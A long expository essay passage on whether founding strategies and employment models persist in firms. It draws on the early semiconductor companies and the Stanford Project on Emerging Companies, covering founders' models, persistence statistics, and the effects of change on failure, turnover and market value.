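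Fairchild's success came from luck as well as skill. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor founders* notes that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik a month after the eight left Shockley's company, and the space race increased demand for silicon transistors. Shockley would have benefited from the same demand if he had kept to his 1955 plan.

Fairchild then ran into trouble. The company opened factories far from its laboratory to find cheaper labour, research became more centralized, and new products began to lag behind competitors'. By the late 1960s Noyce and Moore had left to found Intel, where they allowed research only on the factory floor. Hogan came from Motorola to run Fairchild but couldn't restore its lead. Schlumberger, a French conglomerate, bought Fairchild's parent company in 1979, and National Semiconductor later acquired the chip business.

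Holbrook and colleagues explain this second departure much like the first. Fairchild had invested too heavily in bipolar transistors to switch to the newer MOS type, and its leaders found it easier to start again elsewhere. Moore, however, wrote that the parent company's board had dismissed two chief executives within six months and was about to pass over Noyce for the top job, and that he expected new management to change the firm's character. He also recalled that Intel tried three technologies after it opened, including bipolar, and that a version of MOS happened to have the right degree of difficulty. If he remembered correctly, Intel's founders left because of who would be in charge and chose their technology afterwards, so their departure, unlike some others, did not carry a rejected strategy into a new firm.

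### Belief, ability and fit

A strategy can last because people believe in it, because the firm can't do anything else, or because the strategy still suits the market. The firm histories include examples of all three, sometimes within one firm.

Shockley is the clearest case of a founder who kept his strategy because he believed in it. He could have returned to the diffused transistor at any time before the eight left, since he had the people, the patent licences and early access to Bell Labs' latest methods. In December 1956 his laboratory received Bell Labs' work on masking silicon with oxide, which later became central to Fairchild's success, and he circulated it.

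Sprague seems to have been held back first by beliefs about circuits and later by a lack of know-how and money. During the 1950s R. C. Sprague and his engineers thought of a circuit as an assembly of separate parts, because that was what they had always sold, so they did little research on the silicon methods. By the time John Sprague saw the need, the firm lacked the know-how, and its sales were too small to pay for catching up. Holbrook and colleagues conclude from the four cases that firms kept their early character mainly because change proved difficult, even where managers recognized the need for it. This fits Sprague in the 1960s, when it tried repeatedly to change course, better than in the 1950s, when trying would have been much cheaper.

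The firms also kept their strategies partly because those strategies still suited the market. Sprague's old transistor was profitable in 1963, and Fairchild had no reason to abandon a process that its competitors were struggling to copy. In both firms, the old strategy still worked while the knowledge needed for the next one was building up elsewhere, so it is hard to say when the old one stopped fitting.

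The histories of the four firms record decisions and failed attempts along the way, so they can show how these causes followed one another. They can't show how often firms keep their first strategy, because the four are not a representative sample, although including failures reduces survivorship bias. Much of the evidence also consists of memories recorded decades later, and the most detailed accounts of the break with Shockley come from people who left him and prospered.

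### What larger studies add

In the statistical study *Strategic Change: The Effects of Founding and History* (1989), Warren Boeker found that characteristics of an organization's founding imprint its initial strategy by helping to create internal agreement on one approach. Conditions after the founding affect how closely the organization keeps to that strategy.

The finding about agreement fits Fairchild well. Its founders had already argued out their strategy while working at someone else's company, and they left believing it was right. Such agreement can preserve a strategy without anyone defending it, because nobody proposes an alternative. But it does not show which of the three causes explains why the strategy lasts. People may agree because they share a belief, because they all have the skills for one approach and not for others, or because the approach is succeeding and they see no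 reason to argue. And if later conditions affect whether the strategy lasts, agreement at the start does not guarantee that it will.

A second article, Boeker's *Strategic Change: The Influence of Managerial Characteristics and Organizational Growth* (1997), suggests what those later conditions may be. Boeker found more strategic change where performance was poor, where chief executives and top teams had served for a long time, and where top team members had joined at different times. The performance result suggests that strategies in other firms persist partly because managers keep what works. The result for long service is more surprising, since one might expect long-serving leaders to protect an old strategy. But it concerns executives in general, and founders may behave differently.

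*Defining the relationship among founding resources, strategies, and performance in technology-intensive new ventures* (Newbert, Kirchhoff and Walsh, 2007) examined independent firms founded over a fifty-year period in the semiconductor silicon industry. Firms that began with managerial skills tended to start from what customers wanted, while those that began with technical skills tended to start from what the technology could do. Shockley fits the technical pattern. Fairchild's founders were just as technical, but they concentrated on a product they could sell because they had watched Shockley neglect it. The study measures strategy at founding, so it cannot show whether the strategy lasted.

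Kathleen Eisenhardt and Claudia Schoonhoven's 1990 study of American semiconductor ventures, as summarized in AcaWiki's *Organizational growth*, found that founding teams affected growth more than later chief executives did, and that this effect increased as the firms aged. But the effect could increase even in firms that had replaced their original strategies, because an early lead in sales can compound for years.

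Boeker found in 1997 that poor performance was associated with strategic change. Shockley's laboratory, however, kept its strategy despite having no appreciable sales for years. Poor results change a strategy only if someone who is concerned about them has the power to act, and at Shockley's laboratory that person was Beckman. He had the chance to act in 1957 but didn't, and in 1960 he lost patience and sold the firm.

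## What Silicon Valley start-ups kept from their founders and first hires

To measure how often founding features last, researchers need a much larger group of firms than the four semiconductor makers, with founders they can still interview. In 1994 two Stanford professors, James Baron and Michael Hannan, began the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies to study such a group. The project let Hannan test inertia theory on firms in their first years. It produced about ten journal papers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007).

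The project was mainly about the founder's model, which is the founder's idea of how to choose, keep and direct employees. Founders settle this model and their separate business strategy at about the same time. The model could be expected to last because the first employees accept their jobs on certain terms and expect the firm to honour them, and because in inertia theory it is part of an organization's core.

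### The firms and the interviews

According to *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), the team used two commercial directories to list 676 Silicon Valley technology companies that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees. It wrote to 250, and 109 took part. Two more rounds in 1995 brought the total to 173. The firms worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical or biological technology. The team limited age because people forget a firm's early years, and set a minimum size because very small firms have little need for a personnel system. About a tenth of the firms turned out to be older than ten years, but the typical firm was six years old.

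Students from Stanford's business school interviewed each chief executive, who then named the founder best able to describe the firm's origins and the person who knew most about its personnel practices. The interviewers asked the founder whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the chief executive the same question about the present. Comparing the two answers gives the project its basic measure of persistence.

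The team added some very young firms in 1997 and 1998. Hannan, Baron and colleagues then used company databases, stock-market filings and the press to follow the whole group to 30 June 2001 (*Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, 2006). By that date other companies had bought 70 of the firms, 12 had merged and 7 had closed. Another 11 had disappeared, with no working phone number or web page.

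M. Diane Burton, who helped design the project, found that the founders had quite different ideas about how to run a company. Most of the firms began between 1982 and 1994, in one valley, with access to the same lawyers, investors and engineers. They should have started out much alike if the period and place of founding alone shaped new organizations. In *The Company They Keep*, Burton (2001) points out that organizational theory predicts one dominant employment model, at least within an industry.

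### Five models of employment

The researchers didn't begin with a list of models. They read the interview transcripts and found that founders' answers differed in three ways.

*Attachment* is whatever keeps an employee at the firm. Some founders relied on interesting work and some on money. Others wanted the firm to feel like a family, which the researchers labelled "love". One of these founders recalled that Bill Hewlett of Hewlett-Packard still flipped hamburgers at the company picnic.

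*Selection* is the basis for hiring. A founder might look for the skills to do an immediate task, long-term potential, or a good fit with colleagues.

*Control* is how the firm directs and coordinates work. Founders could rely on colleagues and the firm's culture, the standards that professionals learn in training, formal procedures, or their own supervision.

Three kinds of attachment, three of selection and four of control make 36 possible combinations. Burton could classify 154 founders on all three dimensions, and 88 of them (57 per cent) used one of just five combinations.

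| Founder's model | Attachment | Selection | Control | Share of 154 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 32.5% |
| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional standards | 8.4% |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Colleagues and culture | 7.1% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 5.2% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 3.9% |

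Each model is based on an arrangement that people know from elsewhere. A star firm resembles a university laboratory, which recruits the most promising scientists and leaves them alone. An engineering firm resembles a project team. A founder with the autocracy model described it as "you work, you get paid". Of the 66 firms that fit none of the five models, 64 differed from at least one model on only one dimension.

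The founders' answers to the interviewers drew partly on their own lives. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports that, among the first hundred firms, five-sixths of those with family or friends as key partners used the commitment model, compared with fewer than 30 per cent overall. About a third of the founders could not describe any model, and one of them said that "models are a source of failure for start-ups."

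The classification is less solid than the table suggests. In 1996 the researchers used four models, including a "factory" model for firms that relied on pay and close supervision, and they assigned borderline firms more generously than they did later. That year they counted 80 per cent of the medical firms as star firms, compared with 42 per cent of medical and research firms under the later, narrower definition and in a larger sample. When founders gave vague answers, the coders defaulted to interesting work, skills and control by colleagues. Together these make up the engineering model, so it includes some founders who hadn't thought much about the question.

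### How many firms kept the founder's model

Hannan and his co-authors had answers from both the founder and the current chief executive of 156 firms. They sorted each answer into one of the five models or a residual category for all other combinations. In 94 firms, or 60 per cent, the two answers fell into the same category.

Some of those matches would occur even if chief executives paid no attention to the founder. Engineering was common among both founders and chief executives, so the two would often match by chance. The estimated number of chance matches for a model is the number of founders with it times the number of chief executives with it, divided by 156. For engineering that is 49 × 37 ÷ 156, or about 12 firms, compared with the actual number of 25.

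| Model | Founders with this model | Firms where the current chief executive had the same model | Matches expected by chance | All current chief executives with this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 49 | 25 | 11.6 | 37 |
| Star | 13 | 6 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Commitment | 11 | 7 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Bureaucracy | 8 | 5 | 1.3 | 26 |
| Autocracy | 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Any other combination | 70 | 48 | 31.9 | 71 |
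| **Total** | **156** | **94** | **46.3** | **156** |

Chance alone would therefore produce about 46 matches, or 30 per cent of the firms. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this. It divides the agreement beyond chance, here 60.3 − 29.7 = 30.6 percentage points, by the most that was possible, 100 − 29.7 = 70.3 points. The result is about 0.44, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The founder's model clearly had some lasting effect, but much had changed within a few years.

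About half of the matches are in the residual category, where two firms may have little in common. The 86 firms that began with one of the five models are a better test. Of these, 46 (53 per cent) still had that model, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

Of the 40 firms that left their original model, 23 moved to a mixture of models and 17 to another of the five. Thirteen of those 17 became bureaucracies, and 12 of the 13 had started with the engineering model. As a result, only 8 founders but 26 chief executives had the bureaucracy model. The engineering and bureaucracy models both offer interesting work and hire for skills. They differ only in control, which engineering leaves to colleagues and bureaucracy puts into written procedures. The 12 firms that switched from one to the other therefore kept two-thirds of their original model, though they are counted as having changed it.

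Growth is the obvious explanation for the move to formal procedures. Twenty engineers in one room can settle most things by talking, which is no longer possible with two hundred. In the first hundred firms, Baron and his co-authors examined 25 personnel practices, from organization charts to bonuses, and found that growth in staff affected how soon firms adopted 18 of them. Age itself mattered for only seven, and older firms were slower to adopt two of those. In terms of the imprinting thesis, the main change in these young firms' surroundings was their own growth, which removed some of the reasons for informal control but left the reasons for hiring skilled people intact.

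Hannan and his co-authors also counted 75 firms as having changed their model, although only 62 (156 minus 94) had moved to a different category. They don't explain the difference, but the residual category probably accounts for it. A firm that combined love, skills and formal procedures at founding, and money, skills and formal procedures later, would be in the residual category both times even though its basis of attachment had changed. A firm can't change a dimension and stay in one of the five models, because each model allows only one answer per dimension. If this is right, 13 of the 48 firms that stayed in the residual category had changed on at least one dimension, and 81 of the 156 firms (52 per cent) kept the founder's model in full. The average across all firms was 0.73 dimensions changed, so the firms that changed did so on about one and a half of the three.

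### Who answered, and which firms were missing

A chief executive's model may match the founder's only because they are the same person. In the 2001 paper, 64.3 per cent of firms with a founder still in charge had the original model on all three dimensions, compared with 23.6 per cent of firms run by somebody else. So most of the persistence occurred in firms that the founders still ran.

The gap probably overstates the founder's influence. A founder who answers both questions in one afternoon has an incentive to sound consistent. When two people answer, they may describe the same arrangement differently, and the coders would then record a change that never happened. Even so, nearly a quarter of the firms with new leaders had kept the founder's model on every dimension, and these cases look most like an imprint on the organization.

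A founder and a later chief executive may also choose the same model because it suits their industry, without any imprint. Biotechnology firms recruit from universities, where scientists expect autonomy, so a new chief executive might choose the star model whatever the founder had chosen. This "it still works" explanation fits the commitment model less well. Hannan and colleagues report that commentators had declared that model dead in Silicon Valley not long after the first interviews, yet seven of the 11 firms that began with it still had it. But the sample is small, and the firms that kept the model did well, so it may have suited them better than the commentators thought.

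The project also missed every firm that failed before the researchers could list it. A firm founded in 1986 had to survive until 1994 and reach ten employees to be included. Firms that changed their model were more likely to fail after the interviews, and if that was also true earlier, the figures overstate persistence. Suppose that a tenth of the firms that kept their model and three-tenths of those that changed it had failed before sampling. The 81 firms in the study that kept their model would then represent an original 90, the 75 that changed it would represent 107, and the true share that kept it would be 46 per cent instead of 52. These failure rates are invented, but they show that the bias would have to be large to alter the general picture.

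The researchers tried to limit survivorship bias by choosing an unusually large number of recently founded firms. In 1996 they reported that 7 of the first hundred firms had gone out of business or left the area within two years, and another 14 had merged or sold themselves. They took this as a sign that their sample was not limited to unusually durable firms. But these losses also suggest that many similar firms had disappeared before the project began.

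### Did the founders remember correctly?

Founders described their original model about six years after starting the company, on average. People tend to remember the past as neater than it was, and a founder whose company has become an orderly bureaucracy may come to believe that this was always the plan. If so, a match between the founder's account and the company's current form would show only that the founder's memory had changed to fit the present.

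Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999) offer the best evidence against this in *Building the iron cage*. They measured administrative intensity, the amount of management and administration a firm has for its size. They expected firms whose founders had a bureaucratic model to end up with more administrators than firms whose founders had a commitment model, because a founder who trusts employees to absorb the firm's values needs fewer people to check on them. They found this pattern after allowing for industry and other features of the firms.

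They then compared the founder's model with the current chief executive's. The founder's answer predicted present staffing well, although it described a time years earlier, while the chief executive's answer about the present was unrelated to staffing. If people had been adjusting their stories to fit the present, the chief executive's answer should have been the better predictor.

This is the project's strongest evidence for an imprint, because the number of administrators is a feature of the organization, whereas the table of founders and chief executives compares only people's ideas. The founder's and chief executive's answers agreed in most firms, so the difference in how well they predicted the number of administrators must come largely from the firms where they disagreed. In those firms, the leaders had moved to a new model, but the staffing still fit the old one.

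This result calls for caution, partly because staffing changes slowly. If a new chief executive had arrived a year before the interview, the administrators hired under the founder would still be employed, and the result would reflect a delay that might disappear in a few more years. The researchers did not know when models had changed, so they couldn't check how long the effect lasted. Founders and chief executives may also distort their answers in different ways. A chief executive brought in to change a company will probably describe the company he wants to create, which need not match its current staffing.

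The team had further reasons to trust the founders' accounts. In 82 per cent of the first hundred firms, the person who reported the personnel practices was not the one who described the founding. The results were about the same whether one person or several supplied the information, and they were no stronger in the oldest firms, where memories should have been worst. Some founders also told the interviewers that their original ideas had been naive, which suggests they were not just flattering themselves. Baron and colleagues still called their findings "suggestive, not definitive", because the accounts were retrospective.

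### What followed from the model

Founders' models affected what their firms did. The 1996 paper compared the three other models with the factory model, allowing for industry, age and size, and found that the founder's model made a statistically significant difference to 18 of the 25 practices. Firms that began with a commitment model introduced background checks on job applicants at about six times the rate of factory firms, which makes sense for a founder who chooses people for fit and wants them to stay for years. Star firms introduced stock options at about three times the rate of factory firms, presumably to keep scientists whom competitors wanted.

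The researchers first estimated that start-ups with any of the other employment models hired a full-time personnel manager at a rate at least eight times that of start-ups with the factory model. When they also accounted for the founder's intended business strategy, the difference shrank to between two and three times and was no longer statistically significant. Founders who planned to compete on technology hired a personnel manager sooner and also tended to have particular employment models, so the data can't separate the two effects.

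In a companion paper, *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*, Hannan, Burton and Baron (1996) found that employment models and business strategies were well aligned when the first hundred firms began. For example, a firm that planned to compete by inventing something new would plausibly choose the star model, because it needed inventors. The alignment later deteriorated, which they attribute to changes in the employment models. This suggests that the business strategies shifted less.

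In these firms, the founders' plan for competing seems to have outlasted their plan for managing people, at least over the first few years. Growth could explain the difference, since doubling the staff puts immediate pressure on informal management but doesn't by itself give a firm any reason to sell something else. The difference also weakens one explanation for why founding features persist. Hannan's later work on cascading change implies that features help keep each other in place when they depend on each other. In these firms, the two plans fitted together at the start but no longer did within a decade, so they can't have depended on each other strongly enough to keep both in place.

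The companion paper also found the star and commitment models less stable than engineering and factory. The 2006 figures support this for star firms but not for commitment firms. Six of 13 star firms had kept their model, compared with 25 of 49 engineering firms and 7 of 11 commitment firms. The discrepancy may come from the narrower definitions or from a handful of firms. Star and commitment firms also had lasting features, such as an earlier stock-market listing, whether or not they kept their model. So a founding choice can still affect a firm that has abandoned it.

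### The first person in a job

A company's first employees may also have a lasting influence on it. The 1999 study has one piece of evidence for this. Besides the founder's model, the researchers looked at the proportion of women among a firm's first employees. Firms with 25 per cent more women later had only about 80 per cent as much management for their size. The researchers had made no prediction, because the existing theories disagreed. The finding is hard to interpret, since the early proportion of women may reflect the kind of business or the founder's attitude as much as anything the women did. It does suggest that a record of who worked at a firm in its first year is useful.

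In a 2007 study of young firms, Burton and Christine Beckman applied the idea to individual jobs. A start-up's first head of marketing usually has no real job description, so that person decides what the job is, including which decisions belong to it, whom to consult and what counts as success. Burton and Beckman called the result a position imprint. They compared it with what people in the industry would normally expect, such as a head of marketing having a background in marketing.

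They then looked at how soon later holders of the same job left. Successors had the lowest turnover when their background was both usual for the job and similar to the first holder's. More surprisingly, people with an unusual background who resembled the first holder also left at lower rates, although they broke the industry's expectations. If an engineer had created the marketing job, another engineer was likely to stay in it longer than outsiders would have guessed. Institutional theory, which stresses the pull of shared expectations in a field, predicts the opposite, but the firm's own history mattered more than those expectations.

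Differences in turnover can preserve the character of a job even if nobody tries to and no founder or written rule requires it. Suppose that half the people a firm appoints to a post resemble its first holder, and that 15 per cent of them leave each year, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Those who match then stay about seven years on average, and the others just over three. Over the long run, a matching person will hold the job about two-thirds of the time, even though the firm chooses at random.

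The study is only indirect evidence of an imprint, because it measures how long people stayed, not what they did. The firm may instead have had unusual needs from the start. A company that sells measuring instruments to laboratories may do best with an engineer in charge of marketing, and engineers would then stay longer in that job whether or not the first holder had been one. Telling the two explanations apart would require firms that changed their product or customers after the first holder left. If successors who resembled the first holder still stayed longer at those firms, the reason would have to be that the first holder had shaped the job.

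### Founding teams and later top teams

Beckman and Burton (2008), in *Founding the future*, asked the same kind of question about the whole senior management team, from founding to the stock-market listing. They compared two views. On the life-cycle view, a growing company adds the specialists it needs in a fairly standard order, so by the time it goes public it has heads of finance, sales and operations whatever its founders did before. On the path-dependent view, the founders' experience limits whom the firm adds later.

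The evidence favoured the second view. Founding teams with experience in only a few lines of work had trouble adding expertise that nobody on the team had, and firms that began with few specialized posts were less likely to develop a full set.

Several mechanisms could produce this. Three engineers who start a company know mostly engineers, so they recruit engineers, whose contacts are also engineers. This is path dependence in the strict sense, because each hire makes the next similar one more likely. The founders may also be unable to judge candidates for a job that none of them has done, or may not see why the job is needed. And a firm that has not created a head of sales position will not be looking for someone to fill it.

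The result could also reflect what the firms needed. Founders with narrow experience may choose narrow businesses, such as making one component for a few large customers, and a firm like that can do without a sales department for years. Its early and later structures would then match because both suit the same business. The number of posts at the start mattered as well as the founders' experience, so the founders' personal contacts are less likely to explain everything. But a narrow business would also need fewer posts, so the firms' needs could still explain both findings.

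## What it cost start-ups to change the founder's model

By the time of the interviews, about half of the firms in the Stanford project had changed the founder's model on at least one dimension. Inertia theory predicts that changing the model harmed them. If it did, founding features would last partly because organizations that drop them tend to disappear, and managers may have good reason to keep an old arrangement.

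### Broken routines and broken promises

Inertia theory usually attributes the harm to the time and opportunities a firm loses while it reorganizes. Changing a core feature may also break what members take to be a promise about the kind of organization they joined. Hannan and Freeman's 1984 example was a university, which often changes its textbooks but would find it extremely hard to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. The curriculum largely determines which departments get money, and people also judge from it what sort of place the university is.

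In their 2006 paper, Hannan and colleagues tried to separate these two dangers by comparing two kinds of change. Hiring a chief executive from outside disrupts working habits but may not change the employees' understanding with the firm, while a new employment model changes it directly. They therefore predicted that changing the model would do more harm than hiring an outsider.

They also gave reasons why the prediction might fail in Silicon Valley. Developing technology quickly might matter more there than how a firm treats its staff. Founders could also see how neighbouring firms managed people, which should make a new approach easier to adopt.

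### Three times the hazard of failure

Most of the firms that disappeared had been bought, which could mean that a firm had succeeded or that it had needed rescuing. The researchers therefore used comments from analysts and journalists to rate every purchase from 1 (abject failure) to 5 (acclaimed success), without knowing which employment model the firm had. They counted a firm as a failure if its purchase was rated 1 or 2, or if it had closed or vanished. This gave 28 failures among the 154 firms with complete information, which they followed for 8,657 firm-months, or an average of nearly five years per firm.

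They then estimated how the monthly hazard of failure depended on changes to the firm, allowing for its industry, revenue, venture capital, the state of the economy and the founder's original model. Changing the employment model alone had a coefficient of 1.18, which is the logarithm of a hazard ratio. The hazard was therefore e^1.18, or about 3.3, times that of a similar firm that had made neither change.

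The table converts their estimates for all three outcomes in the same way. Asterisks mark differences statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Firm counts are for the full sample of 156.

| Change made | Firms | Hazard of failure | Rate of going public | Monthly growth in market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New employment model only | 33 | 3.3 times* | 0.6 times | 5% lower* |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 times | 1.6 times | 1% lower |
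| Both | 42 | 3.1 times* | 1.4 times | 3% lower* |

Twenty-eight failures in 8,657 firm-months is about 3.9 per cent a year. Suppose that firms that had changed their model accounted for half of those months, roughly their share of the sample, and that their failure rate was 3.2 times that of the others. Firms that kept the founder's model would then fail at about 1.9 per cent a year and firms that changed it at about 6 per cent. If the two groups were otherwise alike and their failure rates stayed constant, about 91 per cent of the firms that kept their model would survive five years, compared with 74 per cent of those that changed it.

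The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 times the hazard to about 9 times. The analysis estimates 21 coefficients from only 28 failures, whereas a common rule of thumb is about ten failures per coefficient. The finding about outside chief executives is weaker still, because only 18 firms had hired one without changing the model. Their hazard could have been anywhere from a sixth of the comparison group's to nearly five times as high. So the data do not show that hiring an outsider is harmless, or that changing the model is more dangerous than hiring an outsider.

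### Going public and market value

Neither kind of change had a clear effect on how soon a firm went public. Hannan and colleagues note that going public was probably easier than usual during the stock-market bubble of the late 1990s, so it may have been a poor test of a firm's health.

Among the 42 firms that went public after the first interviews, the market value of those that had changed only the employment model grew about 5 per cent a month less after listing than that of comparable firms. At that rate, if two firms started out equal in value, the one that kept its model would be worth about 5.8 times as much after 36 months as the one that changed it.

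That figure holds only if a firm keeps its whole lead from month to month. In Hannan and colleagues' estimates, however, the coefficient on the previous month's market value is 0.98, not 1, so a small part of any lead fades each month. Allowing for this reduces the gap to about 3.6 times. That is still very large, and it comes from a few dozen young technology firms whose shares soared and then crashed. According to the paper's abstract, an outside chief executive also reduced growth in market value, but the estimate for an outsider alone is small and not statistically significant.

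Changing the model seemed to do more harm when the existing leaders did it than when an outsider did, but the estimates of 5 and 3 per cent are too close together to establish a difference. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the people who made the original promises break them.

### Who left after a change

If a firm breaks promises to its employees by adopting a new model, they should be more likely to leave, especially those who have been there longest. Baron and colleagues tested this in their 2001 paper using annual staff turnover at 101 of the firms, mostly for 1991 to 1994. On average, 13 per cent of employees left each year.

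Baron and colleagues predicted the square root of turnover because a few firms had very high rates. In their simplest analysis, the square root was 2.59 for a firm that had kept the founder's model, and each changed dimension of the model added 0.66. That gives turnover of about 7 per cent a year for a firm that changed nothing and 21 per cent for one that changed all three dimensions. At those rates, about 76 per cent of employees would remain after four years at the first firm and 39 per cent at the second. The article puts the difference in annual turnover at 3.92 points, but that figure comes from squaring the increase without first adding the starting value. The increase per dimension fell to 0.52 when they allowed for the firm's size, age and funding and the models of both founder and chief executive, but it remained clearly significant.

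Firms with a new chief executive also had higher turnover, but most of this difference disappeared after controlling for changes to the model. Employees seem to have reacted more to the new terms than to the new boss. They were also somewhat more likely to leave when the model changed under the firm's first chief executive than under a successor. This fits the idea about betrayal, but the result is also not statistically significant.

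The people leaving might have been long-serving employees who objected to the new model, or new recruits who had expected the old one and left quickly when they didn't find it. Baron and colleagues had no records of individual departures, so they looked at how long current employees had been at the firm. For each dimension of the model that had changed, the share of staff with five or more years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was 5.1 points higher. These figures already allow for the firm's recent turnover, so they suggest that long-serving employees left disproportionately. The evidence is indirect, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

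The effect on turnover also depended on which model a firm left and which it adopted. Turnover was much higher in the five firms that left the commitment or star model for a mixture than in firms that kept their model. The most common change, from engineering or a mixture to bureaucracy, raised turnover less. One firm went from bureaucracy to engineering, and its turnover was lower than in firms that kept their model. A change can therefore disrupt a firm and still improve it if employees prefer the new arrangement, but one firm is not much evidence. Hannan and colleagues looked for similar benefits in their data on failure and market value and found almost none, apart from signs that firms that abandoned the star model went public sooner.

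Higher turnover was in turn associated with slower revenue growth. Among 54 firms with complete figures, a firm with annual turnover ten percentage points higher would be expected to have about $13 million in revenue two years later instead of about $16 million. But when Baron and colleagues held turnover constant, firms that had changed their model grew slightly faster than the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it is real, it is about large enough to offset the loss associated with turnover. So these data don't show that changing the model slowed growth overall.

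Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) give better evidence that losing early employees does harm in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*. They used American census records to find about 25,000 start-ups in which a member of the initial team had died prematurely, and matched each with a similar start-up that had suffered no such loss. Such a death is unlikely to result from the firm's own troubles, which makes it a natural experiment. Losing a non-founder who had joined in the first year lowered employment by 8 per cent and revenue by 12 per cent, and the firms had not recovered ten years later. The harm from losing somebody hired in the second year passed within two to three years.

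These results support one step in the argument, that early employees have knowledge and habits that a firm can't replace just by hiring. They don't show that people who resign over a new employment model are equally hard to replace. Employees who leave because they dislike the firm's new direction might have contributed less if they had stayed.

### Did trouble come before the change?

A start-up may change its employment model because it is running out of money. For example, when cash runs low at a company its founder has run like a family, investors may insist on formal budgets and close supervision. If the company closes a year later, the change came before the failure but did not cause it. Hannan himself described something similar. Rigoglioso (2007), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying that such changes are "frequently made as a cost-cutting measure" and reports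 that some firms tightened control under pressure from investors during a financial crunch.

Hannan and colleagues measured changes to the model at the first interviews and counted only later failures, so the failures cannot have caused the changes. But an earlier cash crisis could still have caused both.

The researchers also tried to predict which firms would change their model, but found no significant predictors beyond industry, revenue and age. The interviews didn't reveal an agreed cause either, though people did seem to agree that the changes had been disruptive. This is only mildly reassuring about whether the firms that changed were already in trouble, because the researchers had little information about how much money a firm had left. Their main measure of a firm's health was revenue, which did not predict failure, so controlling for it can't remove much of the effect of being in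 trouble. They also found no revenue figure for about a third of the months, mostly in firms' early years, and entered zero for those.

Baron and colleagues' turnover study tested most directly whether other troubles explained why people left firms that changed their model. It recorded whether each firm had gone through major layoffs, financial or legal turmoil, or changes among its executives. All of these went with higher turnover, but changing the model still had a strong effect after the researchers allowed for them. They also found no founder or chief executive who said that the firm had changed its model because too many or too few people were leaving. This makes it more likely that the change drove people out. But these checks covered only departures, so a financial crisis could still explain why the same firms later failed.

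On the first day of trading, investors valued firms that had changed their model no lower than others, and these firms fell behind only afterwards. Hannan and colleagues also use this result to support their case, reasoning that an underlying weakness should have lowered the price from the start if investors could see it. But a weakness that investors could not see at first might have emerged over the following months and lowered the price then. The argument also poses a problem for their own explanation, because the firms had already changed their model by the time they listed, and investors apparently did not value them lower for it.

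In *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002) found that replacing the chief executive reduced employment growth by about 11 percentage points a year among nearly 1,400 new businesses in Munich and the surrounding region. They compared each firm with itself before and after a change, a method known as fixed effects, which removes any lasting difference between strong and weak firms. Under this method, moving, taking on more space, raising more capital and changing legal form did not increase growth. An ordinary comparison between firms was misleading, because firms that made any of those four changes grew faster than others and replacing the chief executive appeared to make no difference.

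Hannan and colleagues could not make this correction. They didn't know when each firm had changed its model, and a firm can fail only once, so there is no earlier failure rate to compare with the later one. Even if they could have made it, the correction removes only differences that stay constant over time, so it would not account for a firm that is healthy for years and then runs out of money.

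Beck and colleagues also questioned the finding, reported for airlines and Finnish newspapers, that one change makes the next more likely. In records from a German bank, a manufacturer and Viennese newspapers, they found that each change made the next less likely once they compared each rule or newspaper only with itself. Their method may exaggerate this effect because it treats the total number of changes in a rule's history as fixed, so each change leaves fewer to come.

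*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) examined 11,929 start-ups funded by venture capital, about 15 per cent of which had replaced at least one founder. Those firms were less likely to go public or be sold, but investors may replace founders because a firm is already struggling. To account for this, the study used changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival. Where these agreements became harder to enforce, replacement executives were easier to find, and firms replaced more founders for reasons unrelated to their own condition. These additional replacements improved a firm's chances of a stock-market listing or an attractive sale, reversing the result of the simple comparison. The method assumes that the laws affected start-ups only through founder replacement, which is debatable because weaker non-compete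 agreements also make it easier to hire engineers.

Nobody has found a comparable outside event that pushes some start-ups and not others to change their employment model. Until somebody does, the size of the effect on failure remains uncertain, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Firms that changed their model during a crisis probably make the change look more dangerous than it is. But many firms in this sample moved to formal procedures because they were growing, and growing firms are usually healthy, which would make the change look safer than it is. The link with turnover is better supported than the link with failure because it rests on more data and held up in more checks.

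### The commitment firms that never failed

None of the 11 firms that began with the commitment model failed during the study. Hannan and colleagues call this a strong effect, but with so few firms it could be chance. About 18 per cent of all the firms failed, and if the commitment firms had faced the same risk, all 11 would have survived with a probability of about 11 per cent (0.82 to the 11th power).

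Seven of the 11 had also kept their model, and firms that kept their model failed less often, whichever model it was. With the five-year survival rates calculated above, the chance of no failures rises to about 15 per cent. The published test statistic for the commitment model is very large, but this is a side effect of the method. When a group has no failures, the estimated hazard falls towards zero and the usual measure of uncertainty becomes unreliable. The same analysis gives a similarly large statistic for research firms, of which there were only two. The commitment model may well have helped firms survive, but 11 firms are too few to establish that.

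### Changing the strategy

These harms all relate to changes in how a firm employs people. Hannan and colleagues also asked founders and chief executives about their business strategy and sorted the answers into five types: inventing new technology, improving existing technology, marketing and customer service, a combination of these, and low cost. They report in a footnote that neither the founder's nor the chief executive's strategy predicted whether a firm would fail or go public, or what its market value would be, after controlling for industry and other factors.

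Switching strategies might still harm a firm even if it makes no difference which strategy the firm has. But the researchers published no separate estimate for firms that switched, and they found no reliable difference in how much harm changing the model did when the firm also changed strategy. The project therefore offers no evidence that giving up its original strategy harms a start-up.

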